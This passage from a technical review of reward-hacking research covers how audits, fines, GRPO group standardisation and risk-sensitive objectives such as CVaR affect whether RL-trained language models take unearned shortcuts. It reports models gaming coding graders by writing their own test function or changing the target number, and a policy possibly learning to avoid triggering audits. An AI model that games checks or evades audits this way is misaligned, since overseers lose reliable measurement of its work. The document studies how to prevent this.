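| Rare, severe | 0.02 | 50 | 0.672 | 0.20 |
| Intermediate | 0.05 | 20 | 0.709 | 0.21 |
| Frequent, mild | 0.2 | 5 | 0.714 | 0.11 |
| Audits without a fine | 0.05 | 0 | 0.680 | 0.37 |
| Gold score for every rollout | 1 | 0 | 0.757 | −0.26 |

Becker's rule predicts equal win rates along the line p × F = 1. The win rate instead rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in p, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.065.

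The rare fine did affect the policy, since the capture index fell by half. But the gold score hardly changed, at 1.72 compared with 1.67 without audits. The policy seems to have given up much of its unearned score without writing much better responses.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to variance. Their algorithm, RLOO, compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other seven rollouts for the same prompt and does not rescale the difference. The lowest advantage in training was −28.7 at an audit rate of p = 0.02, −7.5 at p = 0.2 and −1.3 without audits. At the lowest audit rate, a few fined rollouts therefore dominated each update.

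The audit example shows how such an update can go wrong. Suppose all eight rollouts take the shortcut and an audit fines one of them 60. That rollout has an advantage of −60, and the other seven have +8.6 each. The advantages sum to zero, so the update has no net push away from the shortcut. It pushes the policy hard away from the incidental wording of the fined response and towards the wording of the other seven. With a fine of 6, the advantages are a tenth as large.

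More audits also add more gold scores to training, which could improve the responses even without deterrence. At p = 0.05, audits without a fine raised the win rate by 0.014, about a third of the 0.043 gained with the fine. Wang and colleagues conclude that deterrence accounts for most of the effect. They did not run this check at p = 0.2, where four times as many rollouts receive the gold score.

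Nearly all of the improvement in win rate came from raising the audit probability p from 0.02 to 0.05. Raising it further to 0.2 quadrupled the number of audits but added only 0.005. Per thousand audits, the win rate rose by about 0.001 at p = 0.02, 0.0028 at p = 0.05 and 0.0008 at p = 0.2. The experiment is stronger evidence for avoiding very rare audits than for auditing as often as possible. It tested only one pairing of policy and reward model, and only one expected fine.

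Wang and colleagues also tested targeted audits, auditing a rollout whenever the first reward model's score exceeded a second reward model's score by more than a threshold. This gave the highest win rate of any partial audit, 0.731. But the two reward models disagreed more as the policy changed, so the audited share grew from an intended 5% to 8.2%, and the gain per audit was about the same as for random audits at p = 0.05. The excess of rollouts just below the threshold was 3.7%, compared with 0.1% under random audits. This may mean that the policy was learning to avoid triggering audits, but the interval for the difference includes zero.

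### Why a larger fine can stop mattering

Many training systems for language models use GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation σ. This step, called group standardisation, is absent from RLOO. Without the division, a version of Becker's rule holds for the average update. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that the expected gradient then depends on the audits only through the probability of auditing each shortcut multiplied by the resulting change in its reward. The division breaks this rule because it caps how much any one rollout can contribute to the update.

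To derive the ceiling, let e be the fined rollout's reward minus the average reward of its group of K rollouts.

1. The K deviations from the average sum to zero, so e is minus the sum of the other K − 1.
2. The square of a sum of K − 1 numbers is at most K − 1 times the sum of their squares. So e² is at most (K − 1) times the sum of the other squared deviations.
3. By the definition of σ, all the squared deviations together come to (K − 1)σ², so the others come to (K − 1)σ² − e².
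4. Substituting this into step 2 gives K × e² ≤ (K − 1)² × σ².

The advantage e/σ therefore cannot be lower than −(K − 1)/√K, which is −2.47 for a group of eight and −3.75 for a group of 16. As the fine grows, the fined rollout's advantage approaches this limit and every other rollout's advantage approaches +1/√K, or +0.35 in a group of eight. The update then makes the other rollouts more likely, including any that took the shortcut but were not audited.

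Here are the advantages in a group with four honest rollouts and four shortcuts, one of them fined:

| Fine | Each honest rollout | Each unpunished shortcut | Fined shortcut | Sum over the four shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | −0.94 | +0.94 | – | +3.74 |
| 6 | +0.13 | +0.63 | −2.40 | −0.5 |
| 60 | +0.33 | +0.38 | −2.47 | −1.3 |
| 600 | +0.35 | +0.36 | −2.47 | −1.4 |

Raising the fine from 60 to 600 has almost no effect. A fined group still pushes against the shortcut much less than a group without an audit pushes towards it, and at p = 0.02, 92% of these groups have no audit. Averaged over all of them, the sum is about +3.3 with a fine of 60, and no larger fine would lower it noticeably. So the expected update favours the shortcut, although honest work has the higher average return.

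In a group of eight split evenly between shortcuts and honest rollouts, training discourages the shortcut on average only if audits catch about a quarter of shortcuts or more, however large the fine. If one of the eight takes the shortcut, its advantage is +2.47 when it isn't caught and −2.47 when it is, so audits have to catch more than half. They also have to catch more than half in a group of one shortcut and one honest rollout, because, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, standardising two rewards keeps only the sign of their difference.

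A learner trained this way doesn't strictly maximise the average reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out the difference for pass-or-fail rewards and very large groups. If s is the success rate on a prompt, GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin √s, which gives extra weight to improvements on the easiest and hardest prompts. Dr. GRPO, a variant, omits the division by the standard deviation and maximises s itself. Someone who thinks the average is the right target can therefore object that standardised training was never a proper test of it.

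### Which rollouts to audit, and what a caught shortcut earns

Li and colleagues used two programming tasks in which a model can pass a quick test without solving the problem. In the LeetCode task, a response can define its own test function, which the grader runs. In Countdown-Code, a response can change the target number that its answer has to match. Such a shortcut earns the same reward as a correct solution, and only a stronger check can separate them. The models had 4 billion and 3 billion parameters. Each run started when about a quarter of the rollouts were shortcuts and lasted 40 updates.

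The method that Li and colleagues propose has two parts, one of which is the reward for a caught shortcut. If passing earns a and an ordinary failure earns b, a caught shortcut earns 2b − a, which is as far below b as a is above it. In a group where every pass is a shortcut, this reflected penalty exactly reverses every advantage. A reward of b would instead make all the rewards in that group equal and all the advantages zero, so the audit would remove the push towards the shortcut without creating one against it. In LeetCode, where a = 3.5 and b = 0.5, a caught shortcut earns −2.5.

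The other part is the choice of rollouts to audit. If k of the K rollouts in a group pass the cheap test and the rest fail with the same reward, each pass has an advantage of

√((K − 1)(K − k) / (K × k)).

When rewards are normalized within a group of 16 attempts, a lone pass gets an advantage of 3.75, while each of 12 passes gets 0.56. An uncaught shortcut therefore has the most influence when few other attempts in its group pass. For this reason, the method audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until its audit budget runs out.

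The next table gives the share of LeetCode rollouts that were shortcuts in the last ten updates. All three audit rules used the reflected penalty and a budget of a third of the passing rollouts, and each had three runs.

| Audit rule | Shortcuts in the last ten updates |
|---|---|
| No audits (one run) | 53% |
| Single rollouts at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups at random | 36–52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0–0.2% |

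The successful rule used about half as many audits as either random rule, because fewer rollouts pass as shortcuts disappear, and the audit budget shrinks with them. On new problems, models trained with this rule took shortcuts in 0.1% to 0.3% of responses, compared with 49% to 62% for models trained with random group audits. One Countdown-Code run with each of these two rules gave a similar result.

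Neither targeted audits nor the reflected penalty was enough alone. In single LeetCode runs that audited the eight groups with the fewest passes, the shortcut rate ended at 46% when caught shortcuts earned only the failure reward, and at 0.04% with the reflected penalty. Auditing more rollouts did not make up for a weak penalty either. When the stronger check examined every passing rollout but caught shortcuts earned only the failure reward, between 1% and 21% of the final rollouts were still shortcuts in three runs. Full audits with the reflected penalty eliminated shortcuts in every run.

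The audit budget had a sharp threshold. Auditing a third or a fifth of the passing rollouts suppressed shortcuts in every LeetCode run, but auditing a tenth left shortcut rates of 40% and 45% in two runs. Li and colleagues then tried to offset the smaller budget with a heavier penalty, lowering the reward for a caught shortcut from −2.5 to −11.5. The shortcut rate fell to 2% around the 20th update, then climbed back to 10% by the 40th. When training continued with a fresh optimizer, it reached 45% within ten more updates.

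Saturation may explain why the heavier penalty had so little lasting effect. Two further single runs fit this explanation, since changing the size of a penalty had a large effect only when the change came after standardisation. At the same small budget, multiplying the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1 after standardisation reduced shortcuts to 0.04%. At the budget of a third, setting a caught shortcut's reward to −0.25 before standardisation worked as well as setting it to −2.5.

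However, saturation can occasionally help, because a heavy penalty also shrinks the positive advantages of uncaught shortcuts in the same group, as the previous section's table shows for a fine of 60. With a reward of −11.5 and audits of 40% of passing rollouts, random checks on single rollouts spread this effect over many groups and greatly reduced shortcuts in two runs, although shortcuts rose back to 14% in one. Random checks on whole groups failed in both runs.

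Li and colleagues also calculated whether the audits at each run's starting point would, on average, push the policy towards or away from shortcuts. The direction predicted the outcome in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 whose predictions they had registered beforehand. This is good evidence that the average update matters. But forty updates is a short time, as the heavier penalty's temporary success illustrates, and nobody has tested whether shortcuts return later or whether the method works on larger models. Both tasks also had a stronger check that was reliable and easy to run. Li and colleagues warn that an auditor with blind spots would push the policy towards them.

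### Making the rare event less rare

Importance sampling, a standard remedy for noisy CVaR gradients, can also help a learner that maximises the average. If the designer raises the probability of a rare event from p to q, the algorithm multiplies the event's effect by p/q. Suppose the designer reverses Becker's trade by auditing 20% of shortcuts instead of 2% and counting each fine at a tenth of its value. The fine of 60 then counts as 6, the shortcut still averages 0.8, and the variance of its return falls from 70.6 to 5.8.

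Like CeSoR's sampler, this method requires control over how often the event happens. Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022) needed that control in *FIRE* for server failures, which may occur only 1% of the time. An operator can store a backup of a user's service on another server, but the backup adds a daily cost and helps only when the main server fails. They trained their system in a simulator that generated failures in proportion to their share of total costs, and weighted the updates to correct for the extra failures. They proved that the simplest version of the algorithm converges to the best policy for the true failure rate. The benefit depends on the simulator producing realistic failures.

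Weights can also compensate for checking too few cases. If an audit covers a random share p of the rollouts, dividing each correction by p has the same effect, on average, as a full audit. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) describes the general rule for audits that favour some cases, which is to divide each correction by that case's probability of being audited. Small probabilities produce large weights and unstable corrections. The fine of 60 can be read as a fine of 1.2 on every shortcut, divided by an audit probability of 0.02.

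Group standardisation undoes this correction if the weight goes into the reward. In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues audited 28% of passing rollouts. A full audit would have given every shortcut a reward of −0.8. To match that on average, the weighted version gave each caught shortcut −5.94. In a group of eight with four shortcuts and four failures, catching one shortcut gives it an advantage of −2.42, while the three uncaught shortcuts get +0.59 each. Averaged over all possible audit outcomes, the shortcuts' combined advantage, divided by the group size, is +0.016, compared with −0.468 under a full audit. Training with the weighted rewards ended with 19% shortcuts with standardisation and 0.8% without it, in one run each.

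A method by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman avoids the problem by applying the weight after standardisation. It calculates how a full audit would change the advantages in a group, then divides that change by the probability that the group is audited, so the average update is the same as under a full audit.

Aiming for the correct average update did not guarantee a good model. In three Countdown-Code runs, weighted rewards without standardisation and the method of Sakib and colleagues both reduced shortcuts to about 2% or less, but the resulting models solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than models trained by auditing the groups with the fewest passes first. Models trained with a full audit, whose average update both weighted methods aim to reproduce, came within about two points of the models trained with that rule. Li and colleagues conclude that, for the method of Sakib and colleagues,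 the loss came from the randomness of the estimates and from how the method distributed its audits. When they kept its correction but audited groups with few passes more often, one run recovered most of the lost accuracy. They have not identified which part of the randomness caused the loss.

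## The case that risk-sensitive objectives distort choices

The third view of rare penalties holds that risk-sensitive objectives magnify bad outcomes indiscriminately and so lead to behaviour the designer didn't want. For example, audits can penalise correct work, and a learner that gives penalties extra weight gives these false positives extra weight too. Many of the arguments for this view come from researchers who work on risk-sensitive methods and have run into their side effects.

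### When audits fine honest work

Suppose that F = 30 and that audits wrongly fine 0.5% of honest work. Honest work then returns −29 once in 200 times and averages 0.85, while the shortcut still averages 1.4. For any α of at least 0.02, the CVaR of honest work is 1 − 0.15/α and that of the shortcut is 2 − 0.6/α. The shortcut is better when α is above 0.45, because its extra reward of 1 then exceeds its extra penalty of 0.45/α. Honest work is better than abstaining only when α is above 0.15.

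Under exponential utility, honest work is worth 1 − (1/k) × log(0.995 + 0.005 × e^(30k)). It is the best option only if k is between about 0.05 and 0.105.

| Objective | Honest work | Shortcut | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.85 | 1.4 | Shortcut |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Shortcut |
| CVaR, α = 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | Honest work |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | −0.5 | −4 | Abstain |
| Entropic, k = 0.02 | 0.79 | 1.18 | Shortcut |
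| Entropic, k = 0.08 | 0.39 | −0.28 | Honest work |
| Entropic, k = 0.15 | −1.45 | −4.82 | Abstain |

If honest work earns a reward of h, the shortcut earns g more, and audits impose a fine F on shortcuts with probability p and on honest work with probability q, the window for α runs from qF/h to (p − q)F/g. A designer needs all five quantities to calculate the window in advance, but may not know g and can learn q only by checking the audits. Even 1,000 honest rollouts would contain only about five false positives.

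This problem would also arise without CVaR. A smaller α has the same effect here as a larger fine, so a designer who keeps the average and raises the fine has to choose one between 67 and 200, which is the same window in different units. The example also assumes a very poor auditor. Audits cover only 2% of rollouts, so fining 0.5% of honest work means wrongly fining a quarter of the honest rollouts audited. If the auditor wrongly fined one in 20 of them, any α from 0.03 to 0.57 would work. If it wrongly fined half, the window would close. More accurate audits widen the window, but more frequent ones don't, because they raise p and q together.

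A designer can also look for the window by experiment. Abstaining is easy to see but shortcuts are hard to detect, so the designer could start with a small α and raise it until the policy stops abstaining, which in the example happens just above 0.15. This fails if there is no window, because the policy then goes straight from abstaining to taking shortcuts.

Exponential utility is harder to tune than CVaR. If the fine doubles to 60, the working range for CVaR becomes 0.3 to 0.9, which overlaps with the old range. The working range for k becomes about 0.0035 to 0.035, so every k that worked before now makes the policy abstain.

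### A plan that the agent abandons halfway

*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) calls a policy time-consistent if, at every stage and given what has happened so far, the rest of the policy is still optimal. Maximising the average return gives time-consistent policies. Maximising CVaR may not if the agent reapplies the same α at later steps, as in Lim and Malik's example.

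Suppose nine tasks in ten are easy and return 2 whatever the agent does. The tenth is hard, and the agent can abstain, work honestly or take the shortcut, with the same returns and false positives as above. Let α be 0.1.

| Choice on hard tasks | CVaR before the task is known | CVaR once the task is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |
| Honest work | 0.85 | −0.5 |
| Shortcut | 1.4 | −4 |

Before the agent knows which task it will get, the worst tenth of outcomes consists of exactly the hard tasks. CVaR therefore equals the average outcome on hard tasks, and the best plan is to take the shortcut on them. Once a hard task arrives, CVaR covers only the worst tenth of possible outcomes on that task, so the agent abstains.

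Changing course can leave an agent worse off because its earlier choices may have relied on the original plan. If the agent could get a guaranteed 0.5 by refusing the whole job, it would still accept the job, expecting a CVaR of 1.4. It would then abstain on the hard tasks and end up with a CVaR of 0, less than the 0.5 it could have had by refusing.

One repair is to give the agent a record of its past rewards. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this record the stock and credit Bäuerle and Ott with introducing it for CVaR in 2011. With a discount factor γ, the stock c changes after each reward r to

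c′ = (c + r)/γ.

Dividing by γ keeps past rewards in the same units as future ones. The stock plus the future return therefore stays proportional to the starting stock plus the whole return, so an agent that tracks its stock can still aim at the original target. For CVaR, this means minimising the average shortfall below a threshold b, which is also the rule that Lim and Malik's running threshold gives. Step-by-step planning works again because this objective is an ordinary average. Ávila Pires and colleagues built an agent that uses the stock, and a single trained version could reach various chosen scores in the video game *Pong*.

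In the example, b is 2 and the agent reaches a hard task with nothing yet earned. The average shortfall is 2 for abstaining, 1.15 for honest work and 0.6 for the shortcut, so the repaired agent takes the shortcut, as it had planned. Getting a hard task is already the kind of bad luck that puts an episode in the worst tenth, so the objective adds no further caution after that.

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) shows the same effect in a small grid. An agent gets 3 for leaving on the right and −2 for giving up on the left, but random slips can move it down towards a lava pit, where it loses 15. At α = 0.18, an agent that commits to its original plan keeps going towards the goal even from the row just above the lava, although it would give up if it had started there. An agent that reapplies the same α at each step gives up as soon as it slips.

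A designer worried mainly about shortcuts on hard tasks should therefore not pool all tasks into one CVaR. Applying CVaR to each prompt separately, as Liu and colleagues did, makes each hard task its own starting point and removes the inconsistency.

A related fix is to track the risk level instead of past rewards. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites a proof by Godin that, under technical conditions, a static CVaR plan is time-consistent if the risk level α may change over time, but finding the right sequence of levels is not easy. A single policy of this kind also cannot work for every starting level. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) constructs a problem in which starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to the same state with the same current level of 0.5, yet each requires a different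 action there.

### Caution that compounds

The other fix is to nest CVaR, applying it at every step from the last back to the first. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) defines time consistency as a property of the risk measure itself. If two courses of action give the same reward now and the first is never riskier from the next step onwards, then the first must not be riskier now. Under some further conditions, only nested measures meet this requirement.

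Nested CVaR makes an agent more cautious than static CVaR, as Rigter (2023) shows with an example in the thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Two successive coin flips lead to one of four final costs, of which the two highest are 2 and 4. At α = 0.5, the static CVaR is the average of those two, or 3. The nested CVaR counts only the worse result of each flip and gives 4. In general, nested CVaR can multiply the probability of a bad outcome by up to 1/α at every step, rather than once overall. Over three steps with α = 0.1, it can treat an event with a probability of one in a thousand as certain.

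Gagne and Dayan give a similar example in which the agent can lose 5 only through a series of unlikely events, with a probability of 0.001 even after the first step has gone badly. The nested agent takes a certain loss of 4 at the start to avoid this. In the lava grid, the nested agent gives up immediately.

The gap grows with the number of steps. Consider 100 rounds of honest work with the false positives described above, and α = 0.1. The average total is 85. The static CVaR is about 38, because the agent receives only about two fines on average in the worst tenth of cases. The nested CVaR is −0.5 per round, or −50 in total, so an agent that maximizes it would abstain for all 100 rounds.

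In a companion paper, *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), Gagne and Dayan show that nesting can also make an agent short-sighted. Suppose a single reward of 1 lies three steps ahead, and each step has a 5% chance of ending the episode first. At α = 0.1, the nested measure counts that chance as 50%, so the reward is worth 0.125 instead of its expected value of 0.86.

The designer can offset some of this by choosing a larger α for each step. In the repeated audit example, a nested agent works honestly if α is between 0.15 and 0.45, the same window as for a single round. A static CVaR is the average over the worst fraction of episodes, but nested measures are typically hard to interpret, as *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) notes. The designer may be able to work backwards from a good policy, since *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*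 shows how, under one assumption, to construct nested measures for which a given policy is time-consistent.

### Differences that CVaR ignores

CVaR does not depend on the size of returns above the α-quantile. Suppose three policies each fail in 10% of episodes, with a return of 0. In the other 90%, policy A earns 1, policy B earns 10, and policy C earns either 5 or 17 with equal probability.

| Policy | Average | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Entropic, k = 0.1 |
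|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| B | 9.0 | 0 | 8.41 |
| C | 9.9 | 0 | 7.87 |

All three have the same CVaR, so maximising it gives a learner no incentive to avoid A. The objective itself causes this problem, so even a perfect optimiser would have it. The blindness to success that Greenberg and colleagues describe is instead a failure to find the policy with the best CVaR.

Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, measured how much optimising CVaR can worsen average performance. An established planning method for CVaR, based on the adversary of Chow and colleagues, prepares for the worst possible outcome even after an episode has gone so well that it can't end up in the tail. Rigter and colleagues changed the method so that, in those episodes, it chooses the action with the lowest average total cost among those that still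 let the agent guarantee a total cost no higher than the α-quantile.

In one test, a shop had to decide each day how much stock to buy. With α = 0.02, both methods earned a profit of about 13 in the worst 2% of runs, but the average profit rose from 114 with the older method to 150 with the new one. Maximising the average gave 164, with a loss of 16 in the worst 2%. In a betting game with α = 0.2, the older method stopped betting after winning a jackpot, while the new one continued because it could no longer lose enough to matter. The average final sum rose from 17 to 24, with almost no change in the worst fifth of games. The gain was much smaller for planning drives across Los Angeles, where the average journey fell from 167 to 164 minutes at α = 0.02.

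These results weaken the objection considerably, since they show that a designer can often recover much of the lost value without reducing CVaR. However, the method needs a complete model of the task to guarantee worst-case performance, and a learner doesn't have one. A simpler remedy is to maximise a weighted sum of CVaR and the average. This breaks ties like the one in the table, but Rigter and colleagues point out that it may also give up some CVaR for a better average.

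Exponential utility has the opposite fault. It ranks B ahead of C because C's successes vary, although both fail equally often and C earns more on average. An agent with this utility penalizes a gamble between 5 and 17 as much as one between −12 and 0. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) gives an example with six targets and discounted rewards, in which an agent with k = 1.5 prefers an even chance of 3.3 or 2.5 to an even chance of 7 or 2. This choice raises the worse outcome by 0.5 but lowers the average from 4.5 to 2.9. A smaller k reduces the problem, and k = 0.02 puts C ahead of B again, but it also makes the agent less averse to fines.

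### Counting the same harm twice

Perhaps the most serious argument against risk aversion is that a deployed system runs many times. Suppose the system handles 10,000 separate tasks, the fines add up to the full harm that shortcuts cause, and there are no false positives. With F = 30, honest work earns 10,000, while shortcuts earn 14,000 on average after fines, with a standard deviation of 420. Even in the worst tenth of cases, shortcuts earn an average of about 13,300.

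A CVaR learner with α = 0.1 values each shortcut at −4, as though taking 10,000 of them would lose 40,000. No realistic run of bad luck would produce a loss close to that size. If the fine is correct, the shortcut does more good than harm, and preventing it is a waste. The fine already accounts for the harm, so applying risk aversion in every episode counts the harm twice.

CVaR itself leads to the same conclusion when applied to a long enough series of rounds. Over the 100 rounds with false positives, taking the shortcut every time had a static CVaR of about 59 at α = 0.1, compared with about 38 for honest work. In a single round at the same α, the shortcut was by far the worst option.

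The argument depends on the losses being independent, but copies of one AI system may all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 2% chance that all 10,000 shortcuts go wrong together. The average total is still 14,000, but over the worst tenth of cases it is −40,000, which is 10,000 times the CVaR of one shortcut. Averaging over many tasks does not reduce this risk, so a designer who wants to avoid large total losses has good reason to be cautious about each task. Most real cases probably lie between fully independent losses and losses that all occur together.

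Irreversible losses are a weaker reason to abandon the average than they might seem. Suppose a deployment can last 1,000 tasks but the first fine ends it. A system that takes shortcuts lasts about 50 tasks and earns 70 on average, while one that works honestly earns 1,000, so the plain average over the whole deployment already favours honest work. It would be a mistake to train on single tasks with a fine that leaves out what the system loses by being shut down.

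It may also be impossible to set the fine at its true size. Rigter's thesis argues that adding large negative rewards makes reward functions even harder to design, can cause irrational behaviour, and obscures what the algorithm is optimising. This supports using a risk measure instead of a huge fine, but only up to a point, because choosing α for a single known hazard amounts to choosing a fine of F/α. The advantage of α is that it applies to every hazard at once, including those for which the designer never thought to set a special fine, but it also applies to every harmless piece of bad luck.

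### Overweighting rare events on purpose

Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, describes how people choose between gambles whose odds they know. It measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, gives losses more weight than gains of the same size, and replaces probabilities with decision weights. A common formula for the weight of an outcome with probability p is

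w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c),

where c is between 0 and 1. This exaggerates small probabilities and understates large ones. When there are several gains or losses, the theory applies w to cumulative probabilities, starting from the most extreme outcome on each side.

Some researchers have used cumulative prospect theory as a training objective, so the agent overweights rare events by design. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, developed algorithms to estimate and maximise this objective. They found that the learner has to estimate the whole distribution of returns, and that the best policy may need to choose actions at random. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later derived a formula for the objective's gradient that generalises the ordinary policy gradient.

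With Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of c = 0.69 for losses, the shortcut's 2% chance of a fine counts as 6.2%, about three times its true value. The 0.5% chance of a false positive counts as 2.5%, or five times as much. CVaR at α = 0.1 would multiply both by ten. Prospect theory therefore overweights the chance of a mistaken fine more than the chance of a correct one, because mistaken fines are rarer.

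Abstaining is the reference point, so its value is 0. With the decision weights alone, honest work has a value of 0.21 and the shortcut about 0, so the agent works honestly. With the full theory, including the extra weight on losses, honest work has a value of −0.15 and the shortcut −1.03, so the agent abstains. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2021) notes that the prospect-theory value is not a coherent risk measure, partly because adding a fixed amount to every return doesn't usually raise the value by the same amount.

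Some evidence suggests that the objective can be useful. In a simulation of a robot moving through a crowd, *Deep CPT-RL* (2021) reports that a properly configured version led to fewer bad outcomes than maximising the average and made the best outcomes only slightly worse. But perhaps only part of the theory helps. In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2023) compared the theory with three alternatives: the plain average, a pessimistic weighting that emphasises bad episodes, and an optimistic one that emphasises good episodes. Simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push objects while avoiding obstacles. After each batch of 30 episodes, the algorithm ranked the episodes by total reward and scaled each one's effect on the update by the slope of the weighting function at its rank.

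In the three environments where all four objectives were compared, the pessimistic weighting gave a higher total reward and a lower cost from collisions and similar events than the other three, including prospect theory, which emphasises both extremes. The pessimistic agents also beat two standard risk-neutral methods, PPO and TRPO, on both measures in five of six environments. In the sixth, they did so only with a milder weighting.

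Markowitz and colleagues suggest that emphasising bad episodes keeps the policy exploring and directs training to whatever the agent currently does worst. Exploration can't be the whole explanation, because a competing method explored more and earned less. These benefits come from better training, so even a designer who cares only about the average would want them. We can infer little from them about rare fines, because at an audit rate of 2%, 55% of batches of 30 shortcuts would contain no fines.

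## Is the objective at fault, or the sampling and the update?

A learner that keeps taking a punishable shortcut may be maximising the wrong quantity, or maximising the right one badly. Supporters of risk-sensitive objectives usually assume the objective is wrong, while supporters of better audits blame the sampling or the update. For a single decision with a fixed fine, part of this disagreement is only about wording, because lowering α has the same effect as raising the fine.

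### A smaller α is a larger fine

Suppose that each option pays a fixed amount u, that an audit subtracts a fine F with probability p, and that α is at least p. The worst fraction α of outcomes contains all the fined ones, which take up p, and enough unpunished ones to fill the remaining α − p. Therefore

CVaR = [p × (u − F) + (α − p) × u] / α = u − p × F/α.

Now keep the plain average and raise the fine to F/α. The average is

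(1 − p) × u + p × (u − F/α) = u − p × F/α.

The two are equal for every option, so they rank the options the same way. With α = 0.1, a fine of 30 counts as 300, and the shortcut is worth −4 either way. False positives don't break the equivalence, since the formula holds for any option that is fined with probability at most α. Policies that choose at random among the options don't break it either. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, CVaR is the maximum of many quantities, each linear in the policy's probabilities, so a mixture can never do better than the best option in it.

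Exponential utility nearly follows the same pattern. At k = 0.1 and F = 30, it gives the shortcut the same value as an average would with a fine of 162. For honest work that audits wrongly fine 0.5% of the time, the matching fine is 182, so no single fine reproduces the objective exactly.

A larger fine can therefore achieve whatever a new objective can, except in certain cases. One is when fines are capped. If an audit can at most cancel the reward, F is 2 and the shortcut averages 1.96, so the plain average favours the shortcut, but CVaR favours honest work at any α below 0.04. Another is when the algorithm rescales rewards, as GRPO does when it divides by the group's standard deviation, because the rescaling can cancel most of the increase in the fine.

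The equivalence also fails when the total probability of bad outcomes exceeds α. Suppose an option carries two hazards that never strike together, each with a probability of 8% and a loss of 30. At α = 0.1, the first hazard alone lowers the CVaR by 24. Adding the second lowers it by only 6 more, because the worst tenth of outcomes then consists entirely of losses of 30. If each loss were instead raised to 300 and outcomes were averaged as usual, each hazard would lower the average by 24.

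Over many steps, a designer can still turn a risk-sensitive objective into an average, but the change to the reward is more complicated. In *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) use a budget that works like Lim and Malik's running threshold. For CVaR, the agent receives no new reward until the end, when it receives a penalty equal to the amount by which its original total reward fell short of the starting budget, divided by α. They prove that for some starting budget, the policy with the best average new reward also has the best CVaR in the original problem. The proof swaps the order of maximising over the budget and over the policy, so that the policy is chosen to maximise an ordinary average. The same construction works for exponential utility.

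A static CVaR or entropic objective can always be rewritten as the average of some reward. But this reward depends on everything the agent has earned so far, and a fixed fine per violation can't reproduce it in general. Rewriting the objective this way doesn't make learning easier either. For CVaR, the regret bound is 1/α times that of the risk-neutral algorithm the agent uses.

### When a response simply passes or fails

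With rewards of only 1 and 0 on a single prompt, exponential utility can't change which policy is best. If s is the success rate, the entropic objective is

J = −(1/k) × log(1 − s + s × e^(−k)),

which rises with s for every k above 0. Its gradient is a positive multiple of the gradient of s. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, add that the same holds inside a group of rollouts. Any advantage that averages zero and depends only on the reward must be a constant times the reward minus the group average, so it pushes every rollout in the same direction as GRPO does. CVaR can't favour a lower success rate either, though it stays at 0 as long as the policy fails more often than α.

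With several prompts, the methods can lead to different policies, because improving on one prompt may make the model worse on another. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CurveRL*, describe several methods as different weights on prompts. The plain policy gradient weights them equally, GRPO in very large groups uses 1/√(s(1 − s)), where s is the success rate on the prompt, and maximising the logarithm of the success rate gives 1/s. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) finds that training on correct answers selected by rejection sampling comes close to maximising that logarithm. Under the entropic objective with k = 2, a prompt that the model always solves gets 7.4 times the weight of one that it never solves, so risk aversion would concentrate training on prompts it already solves.

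An audit creates at least three levels of reward, one each for honest work, unpunished shortcuts and punished shortcuts. A test that could show the value of a new objective also needs at least three levels, so results on pass-or-fail reasoning problems, which have only two, are poor evidence of that value.

### Tail-Aware Post-training

Dong and colleagues make the most direct experimental case for a new objective with their method, Tail-Aware Post-training (TAP). They study language-model agents that use software tools to carry out harmless requests. Acting directly usually works, but a hidden hazard occasionally makes it destructive. Checking first avoids the harm but incurs a small penalty in every episode.

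TAP changes only the way GRPO calculates advantages:

1. Sample G episodes for one request. Dong and colleagues use 32.
2. Standardise the rewards within the group, as GRPO does, giving each episode a standardised reward z.
3. Give each episode a share of the weight, w, in proportion to exp(−2z).
4. Use 1 − G × w as the episode's advantage.

Apart from a constant factor, this is the entropic advantage with k = 2, applied to standardised rewards.

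A two-choice problem illustrates the intended effect. The safe choice always earns 0.6. The risky one earns 1.3 nine times in ten and −1.5 otherwise, for an average of 1.02. GRPO learns the risky choice and TAP learns the safe one. When Dong and colleagues lowered the usual reward of the risky choice to 0.3, both methods learned the safe one. But in the original problem the rare loss, like the fine of 30, is too small to give the safe choice the higher average. For that, the rare outcome would have to earn less than −5.7.

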